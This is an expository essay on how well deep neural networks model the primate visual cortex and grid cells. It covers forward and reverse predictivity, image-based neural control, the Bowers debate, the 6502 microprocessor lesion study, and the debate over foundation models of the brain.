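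Prince, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences* that very different designs also get similar scores, with hundreds of networks within 0.1 of one another in correlation. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) describes a way to change a trained network's weights while keeping its outputs on images fixed, which could change its Brain-Score as much as replacing its architecture would. A slight difference in score between two architectures may therefore reflect only the particular weights each had when training stopped.

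### How a perfect fit can mislead

Let x and y be two independent features of an image that vary equally, and suppose that a neuron responds to x + y. Network A has two units, x and y, and predicts the neuron perfectly with weights of 1 and 1. Network B has three units, x + y, x − y and z, where z is a feature the brain doesn't use. It also predicts the neuron perfectly, with weights of 1, 0 and 0. Because z has a weight of zero, it doesn't lower the score, and neither would a thousand such units, given enough images to fit the weights.

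We can also predict the network from the brain. Suppose the experimenter has also recorded a neuron that responds to x − y. Half the sum of the two neurons' responses is x, and half the difference is y, so the responses predict every unit in Network A. In Network B, they predict two units perfectly but don't predict z at all.

| | Units | Variance of the neurons predicted from the network | Average variance of the units predicted from the neurons |
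|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | x, y | 100% | 100% |
| Network B | x + y, x − y, z | 100% | 67% |

Reverse prediction exposes z, but it requires recordings from enough neurons. If the experimenter had recorded only the neuron for x + y, its activity would have predicted half the variance of x, half that of y and none of x − y. All three would have seemed partly or wholly absent from the brain, even though the brain contains them.

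Researchers can also count how many units a prediction needs, which is one for Network B and two for Network A. *Modeling Visual Cortex with Layerwise Multiscale Manifold Capacity Maximization* (2026) did this for real recordings and found that models of V2, another visual area, differed mainly in how much their few most predictive units contributed, a difference the ordinary score does not show.

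Programs trained only on text can predict activity in the human visual cortex fairly well from captions of the images people are looking at. Some researchers took this as a sign that human vision is organized partly by language. *Monkey See, Model Knew* (2025) applied the same procedure to four people and six macaques that saw the same 1,000 captioned photographs, and the pattern of prediction scores was very similar in both species. Macaques have no language, so accurate predictions can't be good evidence that language shapes the visual cortex. The predictions probably work because captions mention things that any primate's visual system tells apart, such as faces, animals and food.

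### Predicting the network from the brain

Kohitij Kar's group at York University in Toronto has applied reverse prediction to real networks. The university's *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026) announced the work's publication in *Nature Machine Intelligence* on 25 March 2026. Sabine Muzellec and Kar used 1,320 images of ten kinds of object, including bears, chairs and faces, against natural backgrounds, plus 300 drawings, outlines and other unusual versions. Their earlier conference abstract, *Beyond One-Way Mapping* (2025), describes recordings from 288 IT sites in two macaques.

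Networks that explained about half the variance in the neurons often contained units that the neurons could not predict. Reverse scores vary widely, and some are low. AlexNet, the network that started the boom in computer vision in 2012, scored about 0.10 on Brain-Score's older recordings when Muzellec submitted the new measure to the ranking, according to *Add ReversePredictivity (muzellec2026) benchmark* (2026).

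A few hundred recording sites are a tiny sample of IT, so the missing features might be in cells that nobody recorded. To test this, Muzellec and Kar predicted each monkey's neurons from the other's, which worked about equally well in both directions. If the small sample were the only problem, the other monkey's neurons would have been hard to predict too. The electrodes could still have missed features that are rare in both monkeys, but it would be odd if networks had many of them.

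The units that could be predicted from brain activity also predicted behaviour better. In the conference version, 80 people and the macaques had to tell objects apart. In networks as different as AlexNet and a vision transformer, the 10% of units best predicted from IT activity matched their successes and mistakes more closely than the worst-predicted 10% did. This makes it less likely that reverse prediction merely picks out units that happen to be easy to predict.

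Muzellec reports in *Reverse Predictivity at CIAN Postdoctoral Seminar* that giving a network more capacity, or optimizing it for one task, can raise its forward score but lower its reverse score. Engineers' usual improvements may therefore add features that brains lack. Training on several behaviourally meaningful tasks improved both scores. Muzellec still considers artificial networks the strongest mechanistic hypotheses about brain function.

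Others had argued for the same standard. *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (2025) recommends mapping in both directions between model and brain because that is how one would compare two animals. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (2025) proposes that a model's internal activity should differ from a brain's no more than one brain's activity differs from another's.

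A separate team in Toronto then showed that training can raise the reverse score. Kostousov, Kaushik and Laschowski (2026), in *Bidirectional Representational Alignment Between Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, changed how a network spreads its activity over independent patterns, called principal components. In the brain's visual areas, the variance of the i-th component falls roughly as

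λᵢ ∝ i^(−α)

The first component has ten times the variance of the tenth when α = 1, and about 32 times when α = 1.5. Penalizing the network for departing from a chosen α concentrated its activity in fewer components, and the average reverse score rose from 12 to 29 per cent.

However, this made the forward score worse. Kostousov and colleagues combine the two scores as 2FR/(F + R), where F is the forward score and R the reverse, and report that the combination rose from about 20 to 31 per cent. With R at 29 per cent, F must have ended at about 33 per cent, down from the 50 per cent or more that the starting figures imply. They call the loss modest, which seems an understatement. A simpler network is also easier to predict from almost anything. In the earlier example, a network with the single unit x + y would get perfect scores in both directions for the neuron that responds to x + y, but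 you couldn't tell from either score how the neuron comes to add the two features.

### Controlling a neuron

If a network has captured what a neuron responds to, researchers should be able to use it to design images that make the neuron fire more or less by a chosen amount. Prince and colleagues tried this with two versions of a standard network, ResNet-50, one trained normally and the other trained to resist tiny changes that would otherwise make it misclassify an image. Both predicted responses to natural photographs about equally well.

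For each version of the network, the researchers altered ten photographs in 11 steps each, from an image that should suppress a site in a monkey's IT to one that should excite it strongly. They showed the monkey the images the next day. The correlation between intended and actual firing averaged 0.855 over five sites with images from the robust network and 0.470 with images from the ordinary one. In a second monkey, the correlations were 0.711 and 0.308. The robust network had altered whole facial contours, while the ordinary one had altered local textures such as hair and fur.

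Wang, Prince and colleagues (2026), in *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control*, explain how two equally good predictors can differ so much. Natural images vary a lot in some features and very little in others, such as fine detail. Suppose that a neuron responds only to a coarse feature a, with a standard deviation of 10, while a fine feature b has a standard deviation of 0.1. A researcher fits the formula

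r = a + 5b

The mistaken term 5b has little effect on predictions for natural images, where the formula still predicts 99.75 per cent of the variance in the neuron's response. But the quickest way to raise the formula's prediction is to change mainly b. Moving one unit in that direction raises the predicted response by 5.1 and the neuron's actual response by only 0.2.

The control experiment is a much stronger test than more natural photographs, because the researchers predict in advance what will happen when they change something. It covered only two networks and a few sites, but in October 2026 the same team announced a comparison of leading models in the Kempner Institute's *Parametric Neural Control Differentiates Top Neural Network Models of Primate Visual Cortex* (2026). Again, models with similar predictions differed in how well they controlled neural activity.

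A related method uses "controversial" images, for which two models make opposite predictions. In a 2026 interview with Columbia University's Zuckerman Institute, the neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte gave the example of handwritten digits. People and most models read normal digits almost perfectly, so telling the models apart takes an image that one classifies as a 3 and another as a 7. When Prince and colleagues tested their two networks with controversial images, only the robust network's predictions correlated positively with the neurons' responses.

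### The Bowers debate

Jeffrey Bowers, a psychologist at the University of Bristol, had argued for controlled experiments of this kind. In *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (2022), Bowers and colleagues objected that rankings such as Brain-Score mostly use collections of images in which many features occur together. A network can then predict a response by using the wrong feature.

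Suppose that half the objects in a set of photographs are round and half are angular, and that 90 per cent of the round ones are smooth and 90 per cent of the angular ones are rough. The rest have the other texture. If a neuron responds only to shape and a unit in the network responds only to texture, the correlation between their responses is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so the unit explains 64 per cent of the neuron's variance. If the experimenter makes shape and texture independent, the unit explains none of the variance.

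In 2019, Robert Geirhos and colleagues separated shape from texture with images such as a cat's outline filled with an elephant's skin. When people named either the shape or the texture, they chose the shape about 96 per cent of the time, compared with 22 per cent for an ordinary ResNet-50. Bowers and colleagues collected many other differences between networks and human vision. For example, networks are poor at representing how an object's parts fit together, and they can classify images by a single pixel that indicates the category. Bowers and colleagues concluded that networks with good scores accounted for almost none of psychology's findings about human vision.

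*Behavioral and Brain Sciences* printed replies alongside the article. James DiCarlo, Daniel Yamins and others answered that a theory of vision has to start from an actual image and produce a prediction, which most psychological theories can't do. They said that if networks fail an experiment, researchers should add it to the shared tests and look for a network that passes. Tal Golan, Kriegeskorte and others called deep networks a language for expressing hypotheses. Like Doerig and colleagues, they therefore distinguished the failure of one network from the failure of the whole approach.

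Geirhos's experiment partly supports these replies. When his team retrained the same ResNet-50 on photographs repainted in random artistic styles, which made texture useless as a cue, the network chose shape over texture 81 per cent of the time. The mismatch therefore came largely from the training images, not the architecture. But children don't need repainted photographs to learn about shape, so the retrained network still differs from people in how it learned.

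In their response, Bowers and colleagues agreed that deep networks would play an important part in models of vision. They still objected to how researchers infer similarity from scores, and to the resulting hype. They have the better case on that point. Averaging scores over many tests reduces a decisive failure to one low score. A network that classifies objects correctly by their texture is a wrong model of human vision, even if it predicts responses to many photographs. Their critics are right that such failures are a reason to build better networks and run better experiments, and people who build these networks did the later work on reverse prediction and control.

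### Networks trained to navigate

A network can also develop units that resemble neurons without being fitted to recordings, as happened with grid cells. The evidence for attractors in grid cells concerns how the cells keep their activity organized, and it doesn't explain why animals have these cells. In 2018 teams at DeepMind and Columbia University trained recurrent networks in path integration, which means tracking one's position by adding up one's movements. Some units became active at regularly spaced places, as grid cells do. This seemed to show that a system develops grid cells when it learns to navigate.

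Rylan Schaeffer, Mikail Khona and Ila Fiete disputed this in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022). They trained more than 11,000 networks with different designs. Nearly 90 per cent learned path integration, but only about a tenth of those developed even one unit resembling a grid cell.

Whether grids appeared depended most on how the researchers represented the correct position during training. Networks that had to output plain coordinates did not develop grids, and neither did networks whose targets resembled simple place cells, each with one bump of activity around its preferred place. Grids appeared when the researchers subtracted a wider bump from each narrow one, so that activity was high at the preferred place and lower than normal around it.

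The mathematics shows why this choice is so powerful. Any pattern in space is a sum of waves, and a wave with a high wavenumber k repeats at short distances. If the narrow bump has width σ, and the wider one has twice the variance and the same volume, the strength of each wave in the target is

S(k) = e^(−σ²k²/2) − e^(−σ²k²)

The first term, which describes a simple bump, is largest at k = 0, where nothing repeats. The difference between the two terms is zero there and largest at a wavelength of about 5.3σ. If σ is 12 centimetres, that wavelength is about 64 centimetres, and doubling σ doubles it. The researcher's choice of targets therefore largely determines whether the network's activity repeats and how far apart the repeats are.

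Ben Sorscher, Surya Ganguli and others, who had built some of the earlier networks at Stanford, replied in *When and Why Grid Cells Appear or Do Not Appear in Trained Path Integrators* (2022). They pointed out that their theory, published in 2019, had already predicted which targets and constraints would produce hexagonal grids. In the new simulations, grids had appeared where the theory predicted them and nowhere else. In their view, this made the result robust.

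Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that this confirmed their point, because the conditions have little to do with path integration. They also found that the theory only approximately predicts what trained networks do.

The two sides disagree less about the simulations than about what they explain. Sorscher and colleagues explain why certain networks develop grids, but their explanation applies to the brain only if the brain meets the same conditions, which needs separate evidence. Real place cells vary in the size and number of the areas where they fire, and Schaeffer and colleagues found that grids disappeared when they gave the training targets such variety. The stronger claim, that learning to navigate is enough to produce grid cells, is false for most of the networks they tried. Schaeffer, Fiete and others still trained networks in 2023, but with different goals, taken from theories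 of what grid cells are good for, and obtained several groups of grid-like units with different spacings.

### A microprocessor under the microscope

Researchers can't check a proposed explanation of the visual cortex or of grid cells against the right answer, because nobody knows it. Jonas and Kording avoided this problem in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017) by simulating the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip used in the Apple I and in Atari's game console, down to its 3,510 transistors. They treated three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as the chip's "behaviours".

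They removed one transistor at a time, as a neuroscientist might study the effects of damage. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Some of the others stopped only one game. These transistors did simple jobs, such as helping to add numbers, that one game needed in a way the others didn't. A careless researcher might have mistaken one of them for a "*Donkey Kong* transistor".

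Jonas and Kording also plotted tuning curves, and some transistors appeared to respond to the brightness of the last pixel on the screen. They averaged the activity of whole regions and found rhythms like those in brain recordings. Statistical methods for simplifying the data picked out the clock signal, but not how the chip fetches and carries out an instruction. Many transistors switch in time with that clock, so a weighted sum of some would predict others very well without helping anyone understand the chip.

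The usual objection is that a chip works differently from a brain. All its programs share the same few circuits, a clock synchronizes them, and losing one transistor can stop the whole chip. Brains have many kinds of cell, specialized areas and much redundancy, so losing a single neuron rarely matters. A game is also a poor stand-in for an animal's behaviour, because it depends on software that the experimenters treated as part of the chip. Anyone persuaded by Brette's criticism of the computer metaphor has a particular reason to be careful about comparing a chip with a brain.

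Jonas and Kording acknowledged the differences between a microprocessor and a brain. Their experiment shows that a researcher can find clear tuning curves, specific effects of damage and orderly rhythms without learning how a system works, so finding them in a brain isn't enough to explain how it works. The experiment doesn't show that the same methods fail on brains, where some of them have led to discoveries.

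### Foundation models of the brain

The dispute has become more urgent as the models have grown. A foundation model is a large network trained on broad data that researchers can adapt to many tasks. According to The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026), teams are betting tens of millions of dollars that foundation models trained on vast amounts of brain data will keep improving as language models did. Meta, Stanford University and Neuralink all released or began building such models in 2026. In November, the neuroscientists Bing Wen Brunton and Patrick Mineault debated in *The Journal of Neuroscience* whether models that predict brain activity will help explain it, and whether an explanation also requires a model of the body.

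Two papers in *Nature* in 2025 set off much of the argument. One described a foundation model trained on recordings from the visual cortex of mice. Serre and Pavlick (2025), in *From Prediction to Understanding*, report that the model accurately predicted responses to new kinds of stimulus and in new animals. It also captured information about the neurons' types, dendrite shapes and connections. The other paper presented Centaur, a language model adapted to predict people's choices in psychology experiments. Centaur did better than established cognitive models on participants it had not been trained on.

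Supporters see such a model as a "digital twin" on which they can run experiments that would be impossible in an animal. A mouse can view only a limited number of images in a session, but its twin can process millions, and researchers can then test the most informative ones on the mouse. A twin can also help researchers explain the brain. In 2025 Zhuokun Ding and colleagues used one to separate what each neuron in a mouse's visual cortex responds to from where in the visual field it responds, and compared the results with a detailed map of the wiring. Neurons that responded to similar features were more likely to connect than the closeness of their fibres would predict, but neurons that responded to the same place were not. The twin made it much easier to obtain this finding about the mouse's own synapses.

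Serre and Pavlick accept that foundation models could be useful in medicine, for instance in adjusting brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease, but they deny that accurate prediction amounts to an explanation. Ptolemy's astronomy predicted the planets' positions well using circles moving on circles, although the planets don't move that way. In a recent experiment they describe, researchers trained a foundation model on simulated orbits that obeyed Newton's laws. The model predicted the orbits very accurately but failed on related physics problems, so it had apparently not learned the laws, even though they are simple and had produced all its data.

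Centaur has a similar problem. Serre and Pavlick cite tests in which it still predicted choices accurately when given no information about the task, by using patterns in the sequence of earlier choices. People can't do an experiment that way. Bowers and colleagues reported that Centaur could recall 256 digits in a memory test, while most people can recall about seven. Both results count strongly against Centaur as a theory of the mind, but less against the mouse model, which isn't a theory of how people think.

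*Inferring the nature of linguistic computations in the brain* (2022) warns that a trained network can be as hard to understand as the brain, and adds that a simple diagram of mental processes can teach researchers more than a network that predicts better. A defender can answer that a network is at least far easier to examine, because researchers can record every unit, block any connection and then restore it, which nobody can do in a mouse. Serre and Pavlick agree that this is the most promising use of foundation models. For example, researchers can turn a language model's "good" into "bad" by adding a fixed pattern of activity that stands for "opposite". If human concepts have a similar structure, the same kind of arithmetic should work on brain recordings, which experimenters can test.

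The body is harder to add to a model afterwards. Researchers can give a network measurements of a mouse's running and eye movements as extra inputs, and this improves its predictions. But the network takes the movements as given and doesn't represent how the mouse's neural activity produces a movement that changes what the mouse sees next, which is what Brooks thought the computational picture left out. To model this, researchers need either a simulated body that the network controls or experiments in which the animal's actions change what it sees, rather than more recordings from mice watching films.

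Benjamin Cowley of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory and colleagues have gone furthest in making a predictive network understandable. They trained a large network on recordings from macaque V4, choosing new images as they went along, until it predicted responses more than 30 per cent better than competing models. *Compact deep neural network models of the visual cortex* (2026) describes how they then compressed it from 60 million parameters to about 12,000 with similar accuracy. The compact models shared early filters but combined them differently to produce different preferences, and the team could trace how one of them detected dots. This gives experimenters a specific proposal about how dot-detecting neurons in V4 combine their inputs, but they still have to find out whether the real neurons are wired that way.
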